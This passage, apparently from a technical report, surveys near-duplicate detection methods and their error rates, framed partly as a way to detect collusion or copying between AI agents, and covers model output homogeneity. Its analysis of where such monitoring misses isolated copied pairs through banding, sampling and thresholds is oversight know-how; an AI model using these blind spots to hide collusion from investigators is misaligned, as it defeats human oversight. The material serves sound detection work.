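To build inverted lists, the program divides the embeddings into clusters and stores the members of each cluster in a list. It then compares a new query with the centre of every cluster and searches only the lists whose centres are closest. Suppose a million responses fall into 1,000 lists of about 1,000 each, and the program searches ten lists per query. It makes 1,000 comparisons with centres and about 10,000 with responses, for a total of about 11,000 instead of a million. It misses any near-duplicate in a list it did not search, which can happen when two similar responses fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary. Increasing the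 number of lists searched, which Faiss calls `nprobe`, improves recall but slows the search. Searching all 1,000 lists would find every near-duplicate, but the program would have to compare the query with all million responses.

The best-known graph index, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to some of its near neighbours and adds upper layers with fewer embeddings and longer links. A search starts at the top, moves repeatedly to the linked embedding closest to the query, and drops down a layer when it can get no closer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest embeddings found so far and explores their links. A longer list, set by `efSearch` in Faiss, improves recall but slows the search.

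The links take up memory. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), whose paper *PUFFER* presents their own deduplication system, measured about 1.6 KB per entry for an HNSW index of 4,096-bit signatures. A million responses would need only about 1.6 GB, but their process passed its 900 GiB memory limit at about 449 million entries. They also cite FOLD, a deduplication system that uses a graph index and whose developers report 94% to 97% recall on collections of up to 30 million documents.

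Neither type of index has a simple formula for its recall, as banding does, so the user has to measure it. One way is to take a random sample of responses, compare each with the entire pool, and count how many of the true matches the index returns. If exact search finds 5,000 matches for the sample and the index returns 4,750 of them, the recall is 95%. The user can then raise `nprobe` or `efSearch` until the recall is high enough.

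Many programs retrieve a fixed number of neighbours for each response, such as the ten closest, which can severely lower recall. If one agent wrote 1,000 near-duplicates, retrieving ten neighbours for each finds at most 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs, a recall of 2%, even if the index makes no mistakes. Retrieving every neighbour above a similarity threshold is better.

### From candidate pairs to clusters

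Some candidates fall below the threshold, so the program should score each one before reporting it. Alrashed and Orabona do this by comparing full signatures and keeping the pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8. With 112 values, a pair needs 90 agreements to pass. A pair with a true similarity of 0.7 almost never passes, and a pair at 0.75 passes about one time in nine. But a pair at exactly 0.8 passes only about half the time, although banding selects it 92% of the time. Comparing the actual shingles of each candidate pair removes this estimation error, and it usually takes little computation because few pairs are left.

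Some programs do not score every candidate pair. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2026) examines two widely used tools, one from the SlimPajama training-data project and the other Nvidia's NeMo Curator. Both compare only the first document in each group with the others. This reduces the comparisons in a group of 1,000 from 499,500 to 999, but if the second and third documents resemble each other and not the first, the tools miss that pair. The paper's own system, also called SEDD, compares every pair in a group.

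Once the program has its list of similar pairs, it can group the responses into clusters with an algorithm called union-find. Each response starts in its own cluster. The program goes through the pairs and merges the clusters of the two responses if they are different. If the pairs are (1, 2), (3, 4) and (2, 3), responses 1 to 4 end up in one cluster. The program stores each cluster as a tree and identifies it by the response at the root, so it can merge two clusters just by attaching one root to the other. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of pairs.

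Clusters make results easier to read, since 1,000 variations of one answer become a single cluster instead of 499,500 pairs. Labels can also show where the documents in a cluster came from. Alrashed and Orabona use such labels to count the collections in each cluster, and they treat a document kept in several collections as more likely to be of high quality. Counting agents instead of collections would distinguish an answer that one agent repeated 200 times from one that 200 agents gave.

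Union-find follows chains of near-duplicates, so it can put two responses in one cluster even if they have almost nothing in common. Suppose a response has 100 words, and each new version changes one more word, three words after the previous change. With three-word shingles, consecutive versions have a similarity of 0.94. After 32 changes, the first and last versions share only two of 194 shingles, a similarity of 0.01, yet union-find places all 33 versions in one cluster. A short response that is mostly boilerplate can also link two groups that otherwise have little in common.

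A developer who keeps one text per cluster may therefore delete a text that resembles none of the texts kept. Yang and colleagues avoid building clusters across bands, partly because boilerplate would make some of them enormous, but chaining can still occur in their system. It processes documents in batches and stores the band values of documents it has removed for matching an earlier batch. If it removes B for matching A, it will also remove a later document C that matches only B, even though C may not resemble A.

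To limit chaining, a program can keep only the members of each cluster that are similar enough to one central response, or it can split any cluster whose least similar pair scores too low. Two responses in the same cluster may still be dissimilar, so anyone who uses clusters to look for collusion should also compare the two suspects' responses directly.

### Measured speed, memory and accuracy

Three recent systems apply MinHash and banding to collections much larger than a million responses. Their developers ran the tests, and the figures in the table cover different parts of the work, so the running times can't be used to rank the systems.

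| System | Collection | Hardware | Time | Storage or memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSHBloom | 39 million academic documents | one machine with 32 processor cores and 512 GB of memory | 3 hours | 11 GB on disk | F1 within 1% of ordinary MinHash with banding, on a separate set of 50,000 documents |
| SEDD | 30 million news articles | four Nvidia V100 GPUs | 135 seconds | 128 GB of GPU memory available | 97% recall and 99% precision against a full comparison of signatures, on one million documents |
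| PUFFER | one billion synthetic documents | one process on a 112-core server with about 2 TiB of memory | 1.75 hours, excluding signatures | 128 GB on disk | no errors relative to its own banding rule |

LSHBloom, Khan and colleagues' system, saves space by replacing the usual index with Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program uses several hash functions to choose positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, it checks the bits at that item's positions. If any bit is 0, the item is definitely new. If all are 1, the item is probably already there, although other items may have set those bits. LSHBloom uses one filter per band and marks a document as a duplicate if it finds a match in any filter. Ordinary MinHash with banding took more than 37 hours and 200 GB on the same collection.

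The accuracy figure for LSHBloom is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Khan and colleagues measured it on scientific articles that they had duplicated by cutting them short or extracting their text with different programs. Both LSHBloom and ordinary MinHash had recall between 0.7 and 0.9. These results don't show how well either method would find a model's rewordings of its own answer, because rewording changes the text in other ways.

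SEDD is fast because it runs the whole process on GPUs. On the same articles, the SlimPajama program took 5.9 hours with 64 processor cores, and NeMo Curator took 17 minutes with the same four GPUs. Son and colleagues also processed 1.2 trillion tokens in 2.9 hours on 32 GPUs. They measured accuracy by comparing every pair of signatures among one million documents, which found 289,229 duplicates. SEDD reported 283,264 duplicates, and 281,355 of them matched those found by the full comparison. The full comparison relies on MinHash estimates, so these figures don't include the error in the signatures.

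PUFFER, from the AI company Zyphra, stores the band values in sorted files on disk for fast lookup. It needs 128 bytes per document, compared with about 6.5 KB for an ordinary index in memory. The 1.75-hour figure covers only building and searching the index, using band values that Yang and colleagues generated artificially. Making signatures with the ordinary software in their test took about 10,500 seconds per 25 million documents, or nearly five days for a billion at that rate. A separate test on 2.5 billion real documents included every step and took about five hours on eight machines.

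PUFFER's perfect accuracy comes from a test of whether the system followed its banding rule. Yang and colleagues used near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 and unrelated documents with a similarity of 0. The rule almost never errs on such pairs, but with PUFFER's 16 bands of 8, it would treat 61% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7 as duplicates, and PUFFER does not check the matches afterwards.

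The indexes in LSHBloom and PUFFER record that a band value has occurred before but not which document it came from. This is enough to remove duplicates from training data, but finding out which two agents gave the same answer requires an index that keeps the identity of each response, as SEDD and ordinary MinHash programs do.

A pool of one million responses does not require any of these systems. At the speed Son and colleagues measured for the SlimPajama program, processing a million news articles would take about 12 minutes on 64 cores. An ordinary index at 6.5 KB per response would take up 6.5 GB and fit in a laptop's memory.

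### When a GPU can compare every pair

Comparing all the embeddings in a pool is the kind of calculation that GPUs do best. If each embedding has 1,024 entries and length 1, the cosine similarity of a pair takes 1,024 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2,048 operations. Comparing 500 billion pairs therefore takes about 10^15 operations. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has an advertised peak of 312 trillion operations a second at the reduced precision that suits this work. The table assumes that a program achieves 100 trillion.

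| Responses | Pairs | Time on one GPU | Size of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 billion | 10 seconds | 2 GB |
| 10 million | 50 trillion | 17 minutes | 20 GB |
| 100 million | 5 quadrillion | 28 hours | 205 GB |
| 1 billion | 500 quadrillion | 4 months | 2 TB |

The table's estimates cover only the arithmetic. A real program also has to move data and check each score against the threshold. It must discard low scores immediately, because storing all 500 billion scores for a million responses would take a terabyte at two bytes each. Even if the program ran five times slower than the table assumes, a million responses would take less than a minute and ten million about an hour and a half, so up to about ten million responses on one GPU don't need an approximate index. A server with eight GPUs could handle 100 million in a few hours at the assumed speed. At a billion, approximation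 is the only practical choice for most people.

MinHash signatures allow the same approach. Son and colleagues count about 750 billion signature comparisons for a web collection, which its group sizes suggest is their sample of 50 million documents. The comparison stage for that sample took 137 seconds on four V100s, an older GPU than the A100. At that rate, comparing all 500 billion pairs in a pool of one million would take about a minute and a half, compared with 5.8 days at a million comparisons a second. For 30 million documents, it would take most of a day.

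Computing the embeddings usually takes far more computation than comparing them. A model with 300 million parameters needs about 600 million operations per token, so embedding a million responses of 500 tokens each takes about 3 × 10^17 operations, or 300 times as many as comparing every pair. Comparing every pair takes more computation than embedding only above roughly 300 million responses. For the pool of one million, an approximate index would speed up a step that already takes seconds, but it would miss some pairs.

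## Missed pairs, false alarms and rare cases

A program that compares every pair will find copies that banding or an index would have skipped, but it will still discard any copy that the similarity measure scores too low. To estimate how often each error occurs, researchers need a collection in which people have already found all the true duplicates, and few such collections exist.

### The measure and the approximation

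*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) built a labelled collection of duplicate articles from old American newspapers. Local papers printed the same wire-service stories at about the same time, so annotators could find every copy of a story by reading the front pages from a few days. The collection contains 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs. Two articles count as duplicates if they come from the same original, even if an editor shortened one or the scanning software garbled it. Separate reports of the same event do not count.

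Silcock and colleagues tested four methods. N-gram overlap computes the Jaccard similarity of every pair from three-word shingles, while hashing estimates it from ten MinHash values. The bi-encoder compares embeddings from a model the researchers trained on examples of duplicates and non-duplicates. Re-ranking passes the bi-encoder's closest pairs to a slower model that processes both articles together.

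The Rand index is the share of pairs on which a program and the annotators agree, either because both group the two articles together or because both keep them apart. In the test articles only about one pair in 1,800 is a duplicate, so a program that grouped nothing would still agree with the annotators on more than 99.9% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index removes the agreement that chance would produce:

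ARI = (agreement − chance agreement) / (maximum agreement − chance agreement).

On a scale where 100 is perfect, the program that grouped nothing scores 0.

| Method | All test articles | 1930 only | 1974 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| N-gram overlap, every pair | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Bi-encoder | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Re-ranking | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

Comparing every pair instead of hashing adds 1.3 points, and replacing shingles with trained embeddings adds another 16.5. So on these articles, measuring similarity with shingles causes far more error than approximating it with hashing. The duplicates have an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.30, and 19% of them share no run of ten words.

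The index combines missed pairs and false alarms, so the 1.3 points do not measure only the pairs that hashing misses. For 1930, hashing scores higher than the exhaustive comparison, which could not happen if it only lost some of the same pairs. Silcock and colleagues chose each method's threshold on articles from 1955, so the comparison also partly reflects the choice of thresholds.

Embeddings do not guarantee the improvement, since a standard embedding model without the extra training scored 70.0, slightly worse than hashing. The gap between n-gram overlap and the bi-encoder was about 7 points on the cleaner scans of 1974, which are probably a better guide to AI outputs because those contain no scanning errors. An agent that rewords what it copies could widen the gap again.

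Newer papers also report large errors in the measure. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a MinHash search with a threshold of 0.8 that removed only 418 documents from a collection of 298,102 Polish documents from before 1918. The developers then sampled 2,944 documents for evaluation and found that 180, or 6%, were at least half contained in the training documents. A more thorough search by Jaccard similarity would not have found such partial overlaps. *SemHash-LLM* (2026) tested MinHash with banding on five categories of duplicates in web text, where it scored between 0.22 and 0.82. The paper's own system scored at least 0.88 in every category, but its developers ran the comparison, so the result needs independent confirmation.

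The approximation can also be the larger problem. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (*FOLD*, 2026) compared every pair of signatures among three million web pages, which took five days. IBM's program for MinHash with banding took two hours and found 92% of the duplicates. A standard HNSW graph index using Jaccard similarity found only 51%, because many pages tied at the same low score and the scores gave no basis for choosing which link to follow. Bore and colleagues report a recall of 94% to 97% for their own system, FOLD, but this is relative to IBM's program. If FOLD misses everything that IBM's program misses, its true recall is roughly 86% to 89%.

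### How settings determine the misses

Published projects use very different banding settings, so they miss very different shares of similar pairs. *CMASS* (2026) presents a test suite for search agents, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) a collection of Somali web pages, and *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) a language model for the energy industry. The table applies the banding formula to their settings and to those of *Wieszcz-XIX* and Alrashed and Orabona.

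| Project | Bands × values | Missed at J = 0.7 | Missed at J = 0.8 | Missed at J = 0.9 | Selected at J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMASS | 73 × 7 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 44% |
| SomaliWeb v1 | 16 × 4 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 64% |
| Alrashed and Orabona | 14 × 8 | 44% | 8% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 8 × 8 | 62% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| EnergyGPT | 20 × 13 | 82% | 32% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

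(*SomaliWeb v1* itself gives 98.4% recall at 0.8, but its own formula yields 99.98%.)

The last three projects all use a threshold of 0.8 and miss between 8% and 32% of the pairs that only just reach it. Avoiding those misses requires either more candidate pairs or longer signatures. If every pair among a million responses had a similarity of 0.1, SomaliWeb's settings would select about 800 million candidates, compared with 70,000 for Alrashed and Orabona's. CMASS's settings would select fewer than four million, but they need 511 hash functions, compared with SomaliWeb's 64.

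Software often chooses the settings automatically by minimising the area under the error curves on either side of the threshold. This gives every similarity score equal weight, although a real pool has far more dissimilar pairs than similar ones. Khan and colleagues mention that this procedure produces nine bands for a threshold of 0.8 and 128 hash functions. If each band has 13 values (at most 14 would fit), a pair with a similarity of exactly 0.8 becomes a candidate only about 40% of the time.

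Many programs, including those behind *CMASS* and *SomaliWeb v1*, then check the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair, but this can't recover a pair that banding never selected. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model trained on data checked this way, acknowledges that limit and also that the method can't assess meaning.

### Why isolated pairs suffer most

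Banding with 14 bands of 8 misses an isolated pair at J = 0.8 about 7.6% of the time. If a text has nine copies, each with a similarity of 0.8 to it, and the misses are independent, banding misses all nine links with probability 0.076⁹, which is less than one in ten billion. The text will almost certainly be clustered with at least one of its copies.

The misses are not independent, because all nine comparisons use the same signature for the original text. If the nine copies are identical to one another, they either all match the original or all fail to, so the chance of missing every link is back to 7.6%. When they all fail, the program still finds the nine copies but leaves out the original. If the copies differ from one another, the true probability lies between the two figures.

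Overall recall can be high even when a method misses every rare case. Suppose the pool contains one agent's 1,000 variations of a single answer, which make 499,500 pairs, and 100 isolated pairs in which one agent copied another. A method that finds all the pairs of variations and none of the copied pairs has a recall of 99.98%.

Other shortcuts have the same bias. The EnergyGPT developers chose about 10% of the documents in each band group at random and compared only those with the rest. In a group of 100, any given pair has about a 19% chance of being compared, while a document with 50 copies in the group will almost certainly match one of the ten chosen documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a search for repeated passages in 9.8 billion documents, which the developers split into 56 parts and searched separately. If the split is random, two documents have a 1 in 56 chance of being in the same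 part, so the search would miss most passages that occur only twice. A passage in 5,600 documents would appear about 100 times in each part. This works well for removing boilerplate, which was the developers' aim, but someone looking for one agent copying another would need to find passages that occur only twice.

### Average recall in nearest-neighbour indexes

Developers usually tune an embedding index by its average recall, the share of each query's k closest neighbours that the index returns, averaged over many queries. An index with high average recall can still miss all of the closest neighbours for some queries. In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned two indexes to an average recall of 0.9 for the ten closest neighbours on a set of search questions. The graph index DiskANN returned none of the ten for 4.8% of the questions, compared with fewer than 1% for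 ScaNN, which searches clusters of embeddings. Wang and colleagues therefore propose reporting the share of queries whose recall reaches a chosen minimum.

Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned three indexes to an average recall of 0.99 and found that 5% to 19% of ordinary queries fell below that target. These shortfalls can be small, because each query looked for 100 neighbours and missing two was enough to fall below 0.99. Among queries unlike the stored data, such as text descriptions used to search for images, between 51% and 99.6% fell below the target when the developers had no examples of such queries to tune with.

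Some indexes have no bad outliers. *Filtered Vector Search in a Disaggregated Lakehouse* (2026) reports an average recall of about 0.97 in a spot check, with no query below 0.90, so none missed more than one neighbour in ten.

These studies measure difficult queries, not unusual items. An unusual response lies far from most of the pool, much like the image searches, but it is also stored in the index, so the two cases are only loosely comparable. Recall is plausibly lower for unusual responses, but these experiments do not establish that.

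Average recall can also hide a missed duplicate. If a response has only one copy in the pool, the other nine of its ten closest neighbours are irrelevant, but an index that returns those nine and misses the copy still scores 0.9. *ANN Search* (2026) describes a proposed alternative, semantic recall, which counts only the neighbours that people or a language model judge relevant. In a search for duplicates, one could instead count only the neighbours above the similarity threshold.

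An investigator can test an index with little computation by searching for responses already in it and checking whether it returns them. When Bore and colleagues searched for recently added documents, their HNSW index with Jaccard similarity returned the document only 4.19% of the time. An investigator could run the same check separately on responses whose closest neighbours are far away. Loh and Lee's index limits the probability of missing the recall target for every query, but takes about 2.5 times as long per query as an HNSW index tuned to meet the target on average. If the pool is small enough, comparing every pair on a GPU avoids index misses altogether.

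### What a sample can miss

Sampling saves even more work than an index, because the program doesn't embed or hash the responses it leaves out. But it can detect a copied pair only if the sample includes both responses. A sample that keeps a fraction f of the responses keeps about f² of the pairs, so a 1% sample has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a particular copied pair. If the pool contains 100 copied pairs, with no response in more than one of them, a 1% sample has about a 1% chance of including any. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample must contain 17% of the pool.

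Sampling is much less likely to miss large clusters. A 1% sample would contain about ten of the agent's 1,000 variations of one answer, and the chance that it contains at least two is 99.95%.

*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) concludes that the model repeated itself mostly word for word. Exact matching had marked 57.8% of the model-written strings in a 2% sample as unique, and a MinHash search lowered this to 56.3%. But the conclusion doesn't follow if the MinHash search looked for partners only within the sample. Even if every "unique" string had exactly one near-duplicate in the full collection, the search would have found a partner for only about 2% of them, lowering the figure by about 1.2 points.

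One remedy is to compare the 1% sample with the whole pool. This catches a copied pair if either member is in the sample, a chance of about 2%, but requires about 10 billion comparisons instead of 50 million. Another is to sample prompts instead of responses and keep every answer to the chosen prompts. A copied pair that answers the same prompt then has a 1% chance of being kept, a hundred times higher than in a random sample of responses.

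If n independent random draws contain no cases, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is because, at a rate of p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Someone who reads 300 random responses and finds none that reproduces a known source can therefore conclude that probably fewer than 1% do, though in a pool of one million that could still be nearly 10,000 responses.

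The limit is even weaker for pairs. Finding no match in three million random pairs implies a rate below one in a million, so up to 500,000 of the 500 billion pairs could still be similar. If the method finds only 80% of similar pairs, that limit rises to 625,000.

If no two similar pairs share a response, the rule can be applied to all 50 million pairs in a 1% sample of responses, which puts the limit at 30,000 similar pairs in the pool. A cluster of 246 variations of one answer also makes about 30,000 pairs, but a 1% sample has a 29% chance of containing fewer than two of them and so missing the cluster, compared with a 5% chance of missing 30,000 separate pairs. A single cluster would need about 474 members, or 112,000 pairs, before a sample with no similar pairs could rule it out with 95% confidence. Anyone reporting that a sample contained no duplicates should therefore say whether the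 limit applies to scattered pairs or to clusters.

### A hundred copied pairs among 500 billion

Searching the whole pool avoids the sampling problem but produces more false alarms. Suppose there are T copied pairs and N other pairs. If R is the recall and a is the share of other pairs that the method reports by mistake, then

precision = RT / (RT + aN).

Suppose the pool contains 100 copied pairs and about 500 billion other pairs. A method that finds every copied pair and wrongly reports only one in a million of the others would still raise about 500,000 false alarms. Only about one report in 5,000 would be real, a precision of 0.02%. Reading each reported pair for one minute would take more than 8,000 hours.

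A second check has to remove nearly all of the 500,000 false alarms. To reach 50% precision while keeping every copied pair, it can let through at most one false alarm in 5,000. For 90% precision, it can let through at most 11, or about one in 45,000. If it misses a tenth of the copied pairs, it can let through only ten false alarms and still reach 90% precision.

Computing the exact Jaccard similarity removes false alarms that come from hashing, since it rejects every pair below the threshold. It does not remove pairs that are similar for an innocent reason, such as a shared template. In a random sample of 50 false alarms from the bi-encoder, Silcock and colleagues found that 48 were separate articles about the same story and the other two were labelling errors. A stricter text comparison tends to pass such pairs for the same reason the initial search did. A second check for these pairs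 therefore needs different evidence, such as whether one agent could have seen the other's output or whether the shared wording appears in the prompt.

Comparing only answers to the same prompt also helps, if the copied answers share a prompt. With 1,000 prompts that every agent answered and the same false-alarm rate, there would be about 500 false alarms alongside the 100 copied pairs, for a precision of 17%. The false-alarm rate would be higher in practice, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another.

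Precision measured on a small collection does not carry over to a large one, because the number of unrelated pairs grows with the square of the collection's size. Silcock and colleagues ran their methods on ten million articles, with hashing set loosely at 15 bands of two values each. Hashing gave an average of 11.55 appearances per reproduced article, compared with 6.3 in the labelled data and 6.41 with the bi-encoder. They attribute the higher figure to false links that merged unrelated groups.

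### Measuring recall

To measure recall, an investigator can plant duplicates in the pool and count how many the method finds. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) did this by making ten altered copies of each of 531 medical notes, with 10% of the words changed at random. This sounds like a light edit, but a three-word shingle survives only if all three words do, which happens 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. If s is the share of shingles that survive, the similarity is

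J = s/(2 − s),

which gives 0.57. A method with a threshold of 0.8 would be right to ignore most of these copies.

Planting copies at several levels of similarity is better. For each level, the table gives the share of words to change in a long text, assuming three-word shingles and replacements that create no accidental matches.

| Target Jaccard similarity | Words to change |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8% |
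| 0.8 | 3.8% |
| 0.7 | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% |

With 400 planted pairs at a given level and a true recall of 90%, the estimate should be within about three percentage points of the true value. Each original should get only one copy, since groups of copies would make recall look better than it is for isolated pairs. Random word changes test only the approximation. To test the measure, the investigator can have a language model reword the originals and count how many reworded copies score above the threshold.

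Planted copies may not resemble the real ones, so it also makes sense to compare every pair in part of the pool. Son and colleagues chose subsets of a news collection that kept its clusters together, because random sampling would have broken up most of them. Duplicates made up 7% of their subset of 100,000 articles, 29% of the subset of one million, and, according to their own system, about 18% of the full 30 million. Such a subset can show what share of the duplicates a method finds, but not how common duplicates are in the full collection.

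For the full collection, Son and colleagues compared SEDD with Nvidia's program instead, and SEDD found 98.2% of the duplicates that Nvidia's program had reported. SEDD's true recall is probably lower. That percentage would be a fair estimate if the two programs missed documents independently, but both used the same kind of banding, and both have difficulty with an isolated pair just above the threshold.

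*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* compared thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, found few pairs near either, and took this as a sign that it had captured most true near-duplicates. The argument is weaker if banding removes pairs near the threshold, so the counts need correcting for the pairs it misses. Suppose a program with 14 bands of 8 finds 3,080 pairs with an exact similarity of about 0.75. Banding selects 77% of such pairs, so there are probably about 4,000. If a person then reads a random 200 of the 3,080 pairs and judges 30 to be real duplicates, a threshold of 0.8 excludes about 600 real duplicates at that level of similarity alone.

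### Loose and strict thresholds

For duplicates in training data, neither mistake does much harm, since a loose threshold deletes some useful text and a strict one leaves some repetition. The Beam developers used a threshold of 0.95, while *Zyda* (2024), which describes another training collection, tested both 0.8 and 0.4. At 0.8 most of the matches looked very similar, but at 0.4 they began to include the same content in different formats. In a study of how varied AI writing is, a loose threshold does more harm because it counts different answers as repetition. Reporting the count at several thresholds is safer than relying on one.

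Thresholds also do not transfer well between collections. When Silcock and colleagues applied the hashing settings they had used for newspapers to modern web news, hashing flagged 40 times as many duplicate pairs as the bi-encoder did, and they had to switch to stricter settings.

In a search for memorised text, a loose threshold returns many stock phrases, but the investigator can check each match against the source document. A strict threshold misses passages with a few changes, and the results don't show that they were missed. Missed matches also go unnoticed when developers remove test questions from training data, and they can make the model look better than it is. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, removed a training claim if its cosine similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.70. It required at least 0.90 to remove a training claim for resembling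 a test claim, unless MinHash also matched the two. The higher threshold keeps more training data at the risk of leaving paraphrased test claims in it.

In searches for collusion, unlike other searches for similar outputs, missed pairs and false alarms are both serious mistakes. A strict threshold can miss the one copied message that connects two agents, while a loose one flags agents that only did the same task, and there is usually no source document to show whether copying occurred. An investigator can use a loose threshold to choose which pairs to read, then require much stronger evidence before concluding that two agents colluded, especially after testing hundreds of thousands of pairs. How loose the initial threshold can be depends on how similar the agents' answers would have been without any contact.

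## How similar independent outputs already are

Agents with no contact often give similar answers, even when they run on models from different companies. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between two agents' answers therefore means little until an investigator knows how often independent answers to the same prompt reach that score. Several studies measure this for open-ended prompts, and others count how often two models make the same mistake on questions with a right answer.

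### Repetition within and between models

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind*, the paper with the metaphor experiment. Its researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as requests for a motto or a short essay, and selected 100 for testing. More than 70 models answered each of these 100 requests 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness. The researchers then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of a model's 50 answers to the same request. Among the 25 models in the main results, this average was above 0.8 for 79% of the model-request combinations. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection, which almost always answer different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

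The 79% depends on which models are included. The 25 models are mostly the largest or strongest of their families, and the share falls to about 70% across the full set. In the Qwen1.5 family, the average similarity exceeds 0.8 for 23% of prompts with the smallest model and for 84% with the largest. Small models may give off-topic answers more often, which would lower the similarity without making the answers more inventive.

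Different models also give similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

The researchers also took the 50 most similar responses to each prompt and found that, on average, about eight of the 25 models had written them. If each model resembled only itself, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. But nobody has worked out how many models to expect in the top 50 if all 25 answered the same prompt in truly different ways.

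### Different ideas on the same prompt

Responses to different prompts make a weak baseline, because competent writers answering the same prompt will produce more similar text just by staying on the subject. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore searched the original models' responses for pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas. For 50 prompts, they grouped the responses by their embeddings and compared responses from different groups. For 15 of those prompts, they also had a language model read 100 responses per prompt and label the main idea of each, so that the groups didn't depend on embeddings.

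| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by a language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, as given in *Artificial Hivemind* | – | 81% | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't show that two responses share an idea. But the original same-prompt pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often, as one would expect if models often return to the same idea. This doesn't show whether models do so more often than people would.

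The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. The 61% in the bottom row comes from a test of min-p sampling, a setting meant to increase variety. *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure as a share of response pairs, but the matching chart for ordinary sampling counts prompts by their average similarity, so the 61% may also be a share of prompts. The 61% also covers only pairs from the same model, while Schaeffer and colleagues drew their pairs from the responses of 43 models. Some of the gap may therefore exist because a model's responses are more similar to each other than to other models' responses.

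### The river of time

Counting ideas avoids the problems with cosine similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model record what each response compared time to. Of the 750 responses, 604 (80.5%) compared it to a river. The next most common comparisons were to a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

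*Artificial Hivemind* described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. The new count supports the finding that answers are concentrated, but not the second cluster. Of 2,150 responses from the original project, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Time is also an extreme case. It produced more repetition within a single model than any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, travel and the internet.

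These counts also show why rare answers are better evidence of contact than common ones. If two agents both compare time to a river, that is almost no evidence of contact, because two random responses from the 750 would both do so about 65% of the time. Only 22 responses used a glacier, so two random responses would share that comparison less than once in 1,000 pairs. But the collection still contains 231 such pairs, so an investigator who searches every pair for a rare match will probably find one.

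These results need a human baseline, because many people might also choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. *Artificial Hivemind* did not collect human answers to its prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot with paid online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and discarded them. The multilingual study discussed at the start compared models with people, and the gap in its fairer comparison was about 0.09 in average cosine similarity. Models' answers are therefore probably more alike than people's, but by much less than a comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

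### Beyond embeddings

Cosine similarity also misses differences that readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Cosine's correlation with the ratings of meaning was only 0.42, while a measure that matches sentences between responses reached 0.61. Cosine did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form, which depended mostly on features such as lists, headings and length. One pair had a cosine of 0.85, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

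Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with at least 30 responses per model to each prompt. They used 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. To put these on one scale, they turned each into a distance, where a larger number means less similar responses, and calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within).

D_within is the average distance between responses from the same model to the same prompt, and D_between is the average for different models on the same prompt. D_random is the average for random pairs drawn across all models and prompts. N is 1 when responses from different models are as close on average as responses from the same model, and 0 when they are no closer than random pairs.

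| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (1 − cosine) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L (longest common subsequence) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU (shared short word sequences) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

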